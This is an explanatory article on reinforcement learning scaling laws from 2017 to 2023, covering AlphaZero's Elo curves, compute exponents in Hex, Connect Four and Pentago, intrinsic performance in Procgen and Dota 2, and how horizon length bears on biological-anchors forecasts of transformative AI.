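# Reinforcement learning scaling laws from before reasoning language models

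## How is the return to reinforcement learning compute measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent observes a situation, picks an action, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Nobody shows it the right action. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In a board game, the only reward may be +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given after the last move.

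Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and each attempt requires computation. Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOPs) used to produce a finished agent, including those used to run the games or episodes it learns from. Between 2017 and early 2023, a few researchers measured how much better agents get at board games and video games with more training compute. Their results predate language models that reason at length before answering, but people still use them as a baseline for estimating how much those models might improve with more reinforcement learning.

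Results of this kind usually take the form of a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to resources over a wide range. In the standard case, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), a model's test loss (its error on data it did not train on) follows a power law in compute, model size or quantity of data. The paper adds that such laws are still relatively rare in reinforcement learning. Scaling laws are useful in practice, according to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), because a series of small, cheap experiments can predict the result of one that only a few institutions could afford.

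Two easily confused curves can describe how performance grows with compute. In a power law, performance equals k × C^α, where C is compute and k and α are constants, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies performance by the same amount. In a logarithmic law, performance equals a + b × log10(C), so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. With α = 0.5, three successive tenfold increases take a power-law quantity from 1 to about 3.2, then 10, then 32, while a logarithmic quantity might go from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4. For game ratings, the two laws describe the same relationship in different units, even though the logarithmic gains look much smaller.

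### How AlphaZero learns

Most of the board-game evidence comes from one algorithm, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero. It generalizes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) had described two months earlier. Both programs start with random play and repeat the same loop.

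The loop begins with a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of the game's outcome (v). Its weights are random at first, so neither output is useful yet.

Tree search then improves on the network's move probabilities, p. Before each move, the program runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 in AlphaZero and 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero. Each simulation follows one line of play down the tree of possible continuations. At every position it takes the move with the highest total of two terms: the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and a bonus that is large when the network gave the move a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. Moves that keep scoring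 well receive more visits. Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new set, π, and Silver and colleagues report that π usually selects much stronger moves than p.

The program uses this search to play both sides of a game to the end. The game's rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position becomes a training example, paired with the search's probabilities and z.

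Finally, training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. In effect, the network learns to produce in one pass what the search needed hundreds of passes to find. The next round of search then starts from better guesses and goes further. The program plays itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe each cycle as a small gain in strength and in the quality of the games.

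Most of the hardware in this loop is used to play games, and comparatively little is used to update the weights. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate games and only 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. A count of training compute that left out the games would miss most of the total.

### From Elo ratings to a compute exponent

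How strong is the resulting player? A win rate means nothing without knowing who lost. The usual remedy is the Elo rating, which began in human chess, and underneath it lies a simple statistical model known as Bradley-Terry. The model gives each player a positive number, its strength γ, and predicts the score of player A against player B as

γA / (γA + γB)

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. A player with three times its opponent's strength should score 75%; put differently, its odds are 3 to 1.

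Elo is this strength on a logarithmic scale: r = 400 × log10(γ). A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a 200-point lead means odds of about 3.2 to 1, or an expected score of roughly 76%. (Both DeepMind papers of 2017 print the formula with an exponential to base e, which would make 200 points worth only 62%. The AlphaGo Zero paper also equates 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, so base 10 must be what its authors meant.)

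Suppose now that someone trains agents on different budgets and finds that their Elo ratings lie on a straight line against the logarithm of compute, rising by some number of points, the slope, per order of magnitude:

r = slope × log10(C) + constant

Substituting 400 × log10(γ) for r, dividing by 400, and undoing the logarithm shows that γ is proportional to C^α, where α = slope/400 is the compute exponent. Neumann and Gros (2022) set out this derivation in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and observed that scaling laws in game-playing agents had at times gone unnoticed because a power law looks like a logarithm on an Elo chart. The odds of beating an opponent grow as the ratio of the two training budgets raised to the power α.

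At α = 1, an agent with twice its opponent's compute has twice the strength, so its odds are 2 to 1 and it wins two games in three. This is an Elo advantage of 400 × log10(2), or about 120 points. Jones offers a toy model with the same behavior, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two times in three.

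| Compute exponent α | Elo gained per tenfold compute | Expected score with 2× the opponent's compute | Expected score with 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 74% | 97% |

Measured values fall inside this range. Neumann and Gros found about 0.55 for two small games and calculated roughly 1.3 from Jones's data on the board game Hex.

Elo ratings measure playing strength directly, whereas test loss, which language-model researchers plot, can be a poor guide to it. Neumann and Gros had a perfect solver label positions from random games of Connect Four and checked their trained agents against those labels. The error in predicted outcomes first fell and then rose as the networks grew, although the larger networks played better. In their 2024 follow-up, however, larger agents did come closer to a solver's values.

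### The learning curves of 2017

The first prominent charts of Elo against a rough proxy for compute are the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training, and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after about 4 hours (300,000 training steps), and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under 2 hours.

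These charts don't give a compute exponent directly, because their horizontal axes show hours, days or training steps, and the conversion between those units varies from run to run. In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero's Go run took 34 hours to complete 700,000 steps and passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours, at step 165,000. In the final version a year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that the same number of steps took 13 days and that the run passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours, at step 74,000. The preprint's run completed about nine times as many steps per hour as the final version's.

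Compute has to be calculated separately. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, for 3 days and for 40. The longer run produced 29 million games, about six times the shorter run's 4.9 million, and used a network about twice as deep. If the searches were the same size and the games were of similar length, the longer run used around twelve times the compute. However, the paper's final tournament has no entry for the three-day player, so these two budgets don't give a slope for playing strength against compute. Neumann and Gros used outside estimates of training compute to place the two systems on their own charts.

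Both systems improve very fast at first and very little toward the end. Neumann and Gros suggest that this flattening may mean the networks were too small for the amount of compute used to train them. If the pattern they found in small games held for Go and chess (they doubt that it carries over exactly), networks up to a hundred times larger would have made better use of the same compute. A curve for one network shows how that network approaches its own limit, so it is weak evidence about the compute frontier, which is the best performance that a network of any size could reach with a given amount of compute.

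Part of the flattening also comes from plotting strength against evenly spaced days. An agent that trains for 40 days and gains exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute gains 120 points between day 4 and day 8, but only 18 between day 36 and day 40, which looks like stagnation on such a chart. DeepMind also cut the learning rate, the size of each weight update, several times during its runs, which bends the curve for reasons unrelated to the compute budget. The 2017 charts therefore show that self-play turns compute into strength over a very long climb, but not how much strength a given increase in compute adds.

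In the AlphaGo Zero paper's final tournament, the fully trained program had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move. The same network without search, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program that beat the European champion. The 2,130-point gap comes entirely from test-time compute, the operations a finished agent spends on each move. It doesn't measure what search contributed during training, because the network had learned from search throughout. A rating therefore describes a network together with its thinking time, which differs even among DeepMind's own charts. AlphaGo Zero's training curves use 0.4 seconds per move, and AlphaZero's use one second.

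### What an Elo rating leaves out

Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the stronger agent. No one played enough games to observe that. Ratings this far apart are inferred through chains of opponents in between. This assumes that winning is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by a predictable, larger margin. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as the case where this assumption fails completely and the ratings carry no information. Agents that all learned by self-play might share blind spots, which would be a milder version of the same problem.

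Elo is also relative. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so a rating is meaningful only within a pool of opponents or against a fixed anchor. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals in their calculation because, without them, "self-play bias" made the ratings unrealistically high. Such inflation matters for the exponent because stretching the rating scale makes the slope steeper. Neumann and Gros checked for this bias in Connect Four by re-rating their agents using only games against versions of a perfect solver weakened to different degrees. The exponent for network size was almost identical. This is good evidence for one small, solved game, but no one can run the same check on Go because it has no perfect solver.

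Draws distort the Elo scale in the other direction. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. With draws counted as half a point, that is a 64% score, which the blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) calculates corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo. The same post puts AlphaZero less than 700 points above the best humans in chess, compared with more than 1,500 in shogi, and estimates that even perfect chess would rate no higher than about 3,600. That estimate assumes that a slightly randomized top program could always score 10–15% against any opponent, which several commenters disputed. Whether or not that assumption holds, an Elo point need not represent the same amount of learning in chess as in Go, so a slope measured in one game does not automatically apply to another.

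When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, researchers usually report the outcome as a pass rate, the share of test problems that the model answers correctly. They can't use Elo because the model has no opponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out an attempt, and a program checks the final answer against a known one or runs the code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that training then pushes the model toward the paths that ended in correct answers.

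## How much does more compute strengthen AlphaZero, in training and in play?

Each of DeepMind's charts follows a single large network, so they can't show how strong AlphaZero would have been with a different compute budget. Jones instead trained about 200 small networks on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board until one connects their own two sides. Hex suits this purpose because it never ends in a draw and its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size. Jones used every size from 3×3 to 9×9.

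The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents as they trained. The training took about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards. Each pair of snapshots then played 1,024 games, with each agent moving first in half of them.

Jones anchored the ratings by giving a rating of zero to MoHex, a conventional Hex program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Each agent's rating therefore measures how far it falls below perfect play. The best agents split their games with MoHex about evenly.

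### The compute frontier in Hex

For each board size, Jones took the highest rating that any snapshot reached at each level of training compute. These frontiers all have the same shape when compute is on a logarithmic axis. They start flat, at the level of random play, then climb in a nearly straight line, then go flat again at zero, where there is nothing left to improve. Jones fitted all seven boards at once with a formula made of three straight pieces. The climbing piece is

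Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

where C is training compute in FLOPs and n is the number of rows. Ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo, which is the figure people usually quote from the paper.

By the same formula, each added row lowers Elo by 430 if compute stays the same. Making up that loss takes 430/510, or about 0.84, orders of magnitude more compute, so perfect play needs about seven times as much compute (10^0.84 ≈ 7) for each added row. Setting Elo to zero, the level of perfect play, gives a requirement of around 10^11 operations on the 3×3 board and 10^16 on the 9×9 board. In practice, the fastest agent got within 50 Elo of perfect play on 9×9 in about three hours on one graphics card.

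Because the formula has a single slope for all the boards, a good overall fit could hide variation between them. In a harder test, Jones fitted the formula to only the smaller boards and used it to predict the frontiers of the larger ones. The errors started small and shrank exponentially as more boards were included in the fit. The frontiers also showed no sudden jumps, which Jones had thought might appear if agents discovered a key insight at a particular compute budget. This is good evidence that, within Hex, experiments using little compute can substitute for ones using more. It is harder to say how far beyond 9×9 the prediction holds. The formula implies that an 11×11 board needs about 50 times the compute of a 9×9 board, but MoHex can't serve as a perfect opponent at that size.

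It isn't clear exactly what C measures, because Jones capped the training runs in "FLOPS-seconds" without saying which operations count or whether the total includes the search that generates the games. This probably matters little for the slope, but more for the absolute totals. Every run used a 64-node search (a node is one position in the search tree), so leaving the search out would shrink all the budgets by a similar factor, which would shift the curve sideways without changing its slope.

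There are two other reasons to treat 510 as approximate. When Jones rated the agents again using only games against one top agent, to avoid relying on chains of opponents, the results were noisier and the slope was 600. The published code also has an error in one of its tree search constants, which probably affects the results somewhat.

### Does twice the compute win two games in three?

As a rule of thumb for the slope, Jones says an agent needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the time. The fitted slopes give a somewhat higher win rate. With the slope of 510, doubling compute adds 510 × log10(2), or about 154 Elo, which means winning 71% of games, and winning two-thirds takes only about 1.7 times the opponent's compute. With the slope of 600, doubling compute would mean winning 74%.

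The discrepancy is small for one doubling of compute but grows with each further doubling. With a hundred times the compute, the two-thirds rule gives odds of 100 to 1, while the slope of 510 gives about 350 to 1.

The rule attracted attention because it matches a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones speculated that Hex might work similarly, with each agent having a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the agent that picks the better strategy winning. But on the available evidence, Jones would only call the match "serendipity".

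Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Agents Slow Down* that the toy model holds for any distribution of random numbers, as long as ties have zero probability. The best of n independent attempts rates 400 × log10(n/m) Elo points above the best of m, because each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall. This makes the model more useful as a baseline for measuring agents that learn. An agent that kept trying without learning between attempts would gain 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and Hex agents gained more than that.

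*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a player's strength as a number of lottery tickets, with a single draw to decide the winner. Ten times the compute gives a player ten times as many tickets in the toy model and about 19 times as many in Hex, at a slope of 510.

### Trading training for search

All the ratings so far come from agents that searched 64 nodes per move, the same as in training, but a finished agent can search more or fewer. Jones took a selection of snapshots from the 9×9 board and had them play with trees of between 1 and 512 nodes. Larger trees made the same network substantially stronger, although each snapshot's rating eventually leveled off. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the Elo scale doesn't force this, since ratings could have kept rising. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that a flexible formula fitted to part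 of one snapshot's curve accurately predicts the rest.

An agent can therefore reach a given rating with a lot of training and little search, or the other way around. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about 15 times less test-time compute, until the search tree was down to a single node.

Suppose an agent needs 450 nodes per move to reach some rating. With 100 times more training, the 15-fold reduction applies twice, so a network of the same size would need 225 times fewer nodes, or 2 per move. Another tenfold increase in training could at most halve that, to 1 node.

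Whether extra training reduces total compute depends on how many moves the agent will play. If each node takes a million operations, increasing training from 10^14 to 10^16 operations adds about 10^16 operations and saves about 4.5 × 10^8 per move. The agent has to make about 22 million moves before the savings equal the extra training. For a program that plays a few matches, more search takes far less compute than more training.

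Jones started with a similar intuition, that test-time search needs much less compute than training, and so was surprised by the exchange rate. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play over all the positions the agent might meet. That seems to explain why search can compete with training at all, but it doesn't predict the number 15. The number comes from a side project within the paper, on one board size of one game, though people have since used it in forecasts about language models.

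If 15 times more search is equivalent to ten times more training, and ten times more training adds 510 Elo, then ten times more search adds at most about 430. This is an upper limit because the agents with more training tended to have bigger networks, which also use more compute per node during play. Gains in a recent chess system were of the same order. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an AlphaZero-style network, trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs, that rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Counting play without search as a single evaluation, that is an average of about 320 Elo per tenfold increase in search. The gains may be larger than this at first and level off later, and Elo points in chess and Hex aren't interchangeable.

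### Connect Four and Pentago

Jones wanted to know whether other games behaved like Hex. Neumann and Gros tested Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop disks into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place a marble on a 6×6 board, then rotate one quarter of the board, and try to line up five. Players have up to 288 possible moves per turn in Pentago but at most seven in Connect Four, so a pattern common to both games would be unlikely to depend on the number of moves available.

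Their networks were simple, with hidden layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, and they trained each configuration six times from different random starting points. They also defined training compute explicitly:

C = S × D × T × F

S is the number of training steps, D is the number of new positions the agent generates per step, T is the number of search simulations per move (300 here), and F is the compute needed to run the network once. Their product is the compute used to play the training games. Neumann and Gros left out the compute used to update the weights because it was tiny by comparison. Search ran the network about 2,000 times for every backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights.

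The frontier was again a straight line on a logarithmic axis, up to the level of perfect play, but it was much less steep than in Hex. The compute exponent was 0.55 in both games, so each tenfold increase in compute added 220 Elo. Averaging over the six runs of each network size, instead of picking the best agents, gave nearly the same exponent, so the result doesn't depend on lucky runs.

Neumann and Gros then asked how large a network should be for a given compute budget. They had already found that when agents train until they stop improving, strength grows as the number of parameters N to the power 0.88 (0.87 in Pentago). Along the compute frontier, strength grows as compute C to the power 0.55. If both laws describe the same agents, N^0.88 must be proportional to C^0.55, so the best network size grows as C to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. The sizes of the agents on the frontier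 matched this prediction well.

Someone with ten times the compute should use a network about four times larger and use the remaining factor of 2.4 to generate more positions. They should also stop training before the agent stops improving. Agents kept improving significantly after the point where they were the best available for the compute used, but by then a larger network could have made better use of the additional compute.

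When Neumann and Gros extended the line for optimal network size to DeepMind's compute budgets, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both fell well below it, so they suggested that DeepMind's networks were too small. But this is a large extrapolation, since Go, chess and shogi have much larger boards and more complicated rules than the two games behind the line, and DeepMind used a different type of network.

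A small network also has the advantage of playing faster. Neumann and Gros pitted fully trained Connect Four agents against each other with the same test-time compute per move, so bigger networks ran fewer simulations. Bigger networks played better only up to a certain size, which tended to be larger when the compute budget per move was larger. The network that makes the best use of training compute may therefore not be the best one for play under a time limit.

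### Why is Hex so much steeper?

Extra compute strengthens an agent much more when the exponent is 1.3 than when it is 0.55. The table uses each exponent to show how much more compute than its opponent an agent needs for 10 to 1 odds of winning, which is a lead of 400 Elo. It includes Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds that Neumann and Gros covered in an appendix.

| Game | Compute exponent | Elo gained per tenfold compute | Compute advantage needed for 10-to-1 odds |
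|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 510 | 6× |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 66× |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 66× |
| Oware | 0.37 | 150 | 500× |

The Oware exponent is the least reliable, because the largest networks failed to train properly. But the gap between Hex and the other games is too large to be noise, and nobody has explained it. Neumann and Gros suggest that it may come from the games themselves or from the networks. Jones made networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. Draws might also contribute, since they compress the Elo scale and Hex has none.

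Tuning could also explain the difference. Neumann and Gros deliberately left most of their training settings at the software's defaults, and they warn that better settings could change the exponents. They consider the existence of a power law more important than its exact value. This seems the right way to read Jones as well. Both studies found clean straight lines for the same algorithm, but their estimates of how much compute it takes to dominate an opponent differ by a factor of about ten. Someone predicting the return on compute in a new game can reasonably expect a straight line, but would have to measure its slope.

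### Common positions come first

In a 2024 paper, Neumann and Gros tried to explain the power law by how often each board position comes up. Every game of Connect Four starts from the same empty board. After one move there are seven possible positions, each in about a seventh of the games if players choose at random, and after two moves there are up to 49, each correspondingly rarer. The number of positions goes up as fast as their frequency goes down, so a position's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank among the most common positions. This is Zipf's law, best known from the frequencies of words in a language. The positions in AlphaZero's training games follow it closely, with frequency proportional to 1 divided by rank raised to a power between about 0.8 and 1.

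Eric Michaud and colleagues had already used Zipf's law in 2023 to explain scaling in language models. In their theory, a model learns skills in order of how often they are useful, and each skill takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. A bigger network has room for more skills, but each additional one is useful less often than the last, so it reduces the error by less. If the frequencies of the skills follow Zipf's law, these shrinking gains add up to a power law relating error to network size.

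AlphaZero partly fits this theory. Its forecasts of who will win are most accurate for the most common positions and get steadily worse for rarer ones, even though the common positions are harder. They are mostly openings, with a whole game still to come, and a conventional solver needs far longer to work them out. Frequency evidently matters more than difficulty. However, the error rises smoothly as positions get rarer, whereas the theory predicts a sharp step between learned and unlearned skills. Neumann and Gros think this is because positions aren't really separate skills.

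Neumann and Gros also tested whether the distribution of positions affects the scaling law. AlphaZero's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks among the moves its search favors. Changing the temperature in trained Connect Four agents changed both how quickly a position's frequency fell with its rank and the exponent for network size. This happened within a range of temperatures where the agents were no less likely to choose the best move, so worse play can't be the reason. This is fairly strong evidence that the distribution affects the exponent, but the relationship between them was curved, while the theory predicts a straight line. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that they have no complete model connecting positions to Elo, so the work doesn't explain why Hex and Connect Four have different exponents.

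It offers an explanation for why scaling sometimes fails. In Oware and checkers, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The larger networks hadn't reached perfect play, at least in Oware, where agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings.

In both games, pieces leave the board as play goes on, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These endings are therefore among the most common positions in the training data. In Oware, they make up more than 80% of the positions that rank below roughly 160th in frequency. Small networks had little capacity to spare for them, while large networks learned them well but became worse at openings. The gain in endings doesn't make up for the loss in openings, because search can solve a nearly empty board with little help from the network, but not an opening.

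The largest Oware network first got better at judging openings, but lost some of that ability later in training. Neumann and Gros propose that openings are easier to forget because their value keeps changing. An opening that leads to a draw between beginners may be a win between experts, while a position two moves from the end has the same result whoever is playing. As the agent improves, it has to keep relearning the openings but not the endings.

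This remains a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weaker in checkers than in Oware. It also doesn't lead to an easy fix, since removing the late positions from the training data doesn't solve the problem in Oware. If the hypothesis is correct, chess and Go should be less vulnerable, because Go games usually end with the board full of stones and checkmate can come while many pieces are still in play.

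## What happens when the task gives no rating to measure by?

Hex, Connect Four and Pentago have two players, so researchers can turn wins and losses into Elo ratings. Most reinforcement learning tasks instead have a single agent that earns a score. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. For these tasks, researchers usually report the mean episode return, the average total reward per game.

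*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) shows that this average rises unevenly during training. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points in StarPilot, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The shape of the curve depends on both how the game awards points and how the agent learns, so there is no reason to expect a power law.

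### Compute as the yardstick

For tasks that give no rating, Hilton and colleagues measure performance in units of compute. They train a family of models of different sizes in the same way. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a model from this family to the same return, averaged over random seeds.

Suppose three models need the following amounts of compute, in arbitrary units, to reach each return (the numbers are invented):

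| Mean return | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Intrinsic performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 15 | never | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A medium model trained with 40 units of compute averages 15 points, but its intrinsic performance is 20, because the large model reaches 15 points with 20 units. On a chart of intrinsic performance against compute, the best agents at each level of compute lie on the line y = x and the others lie below it. Uneven scoring doesn't affect intrinsic performance, since only the order of the returns matters.

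Performance on the compute frontier now follows compute by definition, so the frontier can't be used to forecast how good an agent will be. In the example, nobody has seen an agent average 20 points, and the table gives no way to predict what 100 units of compute would achieve.

The method can still predict how much experience an untested model size would need to match a return that an agent has already reached. For StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues estimated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest model's final return with about half as many interactions (single steps of play). The infinitely wide network would need about 18 million interactions to average 20 points, around 10,000 times as many as a human. They don't consider the comparison with humans fair, because much of the network's challenge is learning to recognize objects on the screen, which people can already do.

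### How large should the model be?

With performance defined this way, the learning curves fit a simple law:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters in the model, and E is the number of interactions it learns from. The left side gets smaller as performance improves, as a language model's test loss does. The first term on the right is the shortfall due to a small model, and the second is the shortfall due to limited experience. The exponents α_N and α_E determine how fast each shortfall shrinks, while N_c and E_c set the scale. The definition of I fixes β through the relation 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E.

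The law also gives the best model size for a budget. Training compute C is roughly proportional to N × E, so with suitable units E = C/N, and the right side becomes

(N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c × N/C)^(α_E)

A larger model shrinks the first term but increases the second, because the same compute pays for fewer interactions. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which means

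α_N × (N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E × (E_c × N/C)^(α_E)

Collecting the powers of N gives N^(α_N + α_E) ∝ C^(α_E), so the best model size grows as compute to the power α_E/(α_N + α_E). In StarPilot's easy mode, α_N was 0.32 and α_E was 0.60, so the exponent was about 0.65. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.5 times as large and trains on about 2.2 times as much experience.

Hilton and colleagues fitted the law to three kinds of task. The first was playing the video games StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode. These games come from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The second was a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, with up to 82.6 billion interactions per run. The third was a toy task in which the agent labels handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and gets a reward of 1 for each correct label.

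| Task | Exponent for best model size | Growth in best model size per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | 0.40–0.65 | 2.5–4.5× |
| Dota 2 | about 0.76 | 5.8× |
| MNIST | 0.66–0.80 | 4.6–6.3× |
| Language modeling | about 0.50 | 3.2× |

The figure for language modeling comes from a careful 2022 measurement by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. An earlier measurement, using a method closer to that of Hilton and colleagues, gave 0.73. The true exponent may therefore be about 0.5 in every domain, and the spread in the table may come from imperfect experiments. Hilton and colleagues call their results inconclusive on this point.

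They had good reasons to be cautious. They took snapshots at different points of a single run. An accurate exponent can require a separate run for each budget, with its own learning rate schedule. Some of their larger models hadn't trained long enough to reach the frontier. They also had to discard the start of each run, where the law fits poorly, and the learning curves were noisy. They advise against any conclusion that depends on the exponents' precise values.

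These problems are too small to explain the differences in how much training each task needs. To use compute most efficiently, a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2 than on MNIST, although the exponents for the two tasks are similar. Earlier work had found a difference of only about 20 times between small images and language.

### Horizon length

One possible reason is that an action in Dota 2 may not lead to a reward until much later. When a reward arrives, the algorithm has to assign credit for it among the preceding actions. The horizon length, h, is roughly how many steps back that credit goes. Hilton and colleagues varied h from 1 to 256 in the MNIST task by changing the discount rate, which controls how much weight the algorithm gives to later rewards.

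The digits appear in random order, so a label doesn't affect later rewards. With a horizon of h = 1, each label correctly gets credit only for its own reward. With a longer horizon, it also gets credit for later rewards it didn't affect, which adds noise to each update. The variance of this noise grows roughly in proportion to h. Averaging over more samples cancels the noise, and twice the variance requires twice as many samples.

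The number of samples needed should therefore equal a constant, which reflects the difficulty of the task itself, plus a term proportional to h. The measured number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so for large models and short horizons.

Suppose the constant is 1 million samples and each step of horizon adds 50,000. Going from a horizon of 1 to 10 raises the number of samples needed by only 43%, from 1.05 million to 1.5 million. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it 8.5-fold, from 6 million to 51 million. Once the horizon term dominates, a longer horizon multiplies the compute needed for each model size but does not change the exponent.

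The MNIST experiment isolates a single difficulty because the agent gets a reward at every step and never has to explore. When rewards are rare, the number of samples needed can grow much faster. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on chains of school math problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem and only a correct final answer earns a reward. The model solved 83% of single problems but under 4% of five-problem chains, so almost every attempt at a long chain earned nothing. They argue that the samples needed grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Training only on five-problem chains didn't improve performance on long chains, but starting with single problems and gradually moving to longer chains raised accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.8%. The linear rule from MNIST therefore depends on the agent getting useful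 feedback from the start.

### Natural measures in CoinRun and Dota 2

In two of the games, Hilton and colleagues found a measure besides intrinsic performance that improves smoothly with compute. In CoinRun, the agent either collects the coin at the end of a level or gets nothing. The odds of failure (failures divided by successes) fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.40 to 0.48 depending on the difficulty mode.

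This is a compute exponent like the ones for board games, except that the agent is trying to beat a level instead of an opponent. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by 2.5 to 3. An agent that fails 10% of levels would fail about 4% with ten times the compute, and between 1% and 2% with a hundred times. The exponent is a little lower than the 0.55 for Connect Four and far below the 1.3 for Hex. It applies only to agents that succeed at least two-thirds of the time, because the fit left out data from early in training, when success rates were lower.

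For Dota 2, the measure was TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Each extra point took about 55% more compute, and at high skill the increase was larger. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this family of models has a maximum rating. They tried two formulas that include a maximum, but one put it at 35 and the other at 54, so the data don't show where progress would stop.

### What it meant for the biological anchors forecast

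Hilton and colleagues also had a forecast in mind. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could greatly accelerate economic growth. The main version of the estimate multiplies three quantities:

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, based on an estimate for the human brain. The term in parentheses is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters, where K and α come from scaling laws. H is the effective horizon length, or how many seconds of experience make up one data point. In Epoch AI's summary, H is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system makes it better or worse.

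Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Depending on H, the median estimate ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

Hilton and colleagues' results support the general form of this calculation. Their exponents for model size fall in a range that includes those for language and images, and the amount of training needed varies enormously between tasks. However, the MNIST experiment suggests that data requirements aren't simply proportional to the horizon. According to a reply under *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, an Alignment Forum post about the paper, this lowers the compute estimate, but rare rewards, which the experiment ignored, could raise it again.

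The exponent is also a problem for a forecast that extrapolates this far. If the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.5, a model 100,000 times larger needs 10^10 times the compute. With an exponent of 0.76, it needs about 10^6.6 times the compute, less than a thousandth as much. Both values are within the range that Hilton and colleagues measured.

Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Horizon length is hard to measure, and developers can do most of the training on shorter tasks, as the math chains illustrate.

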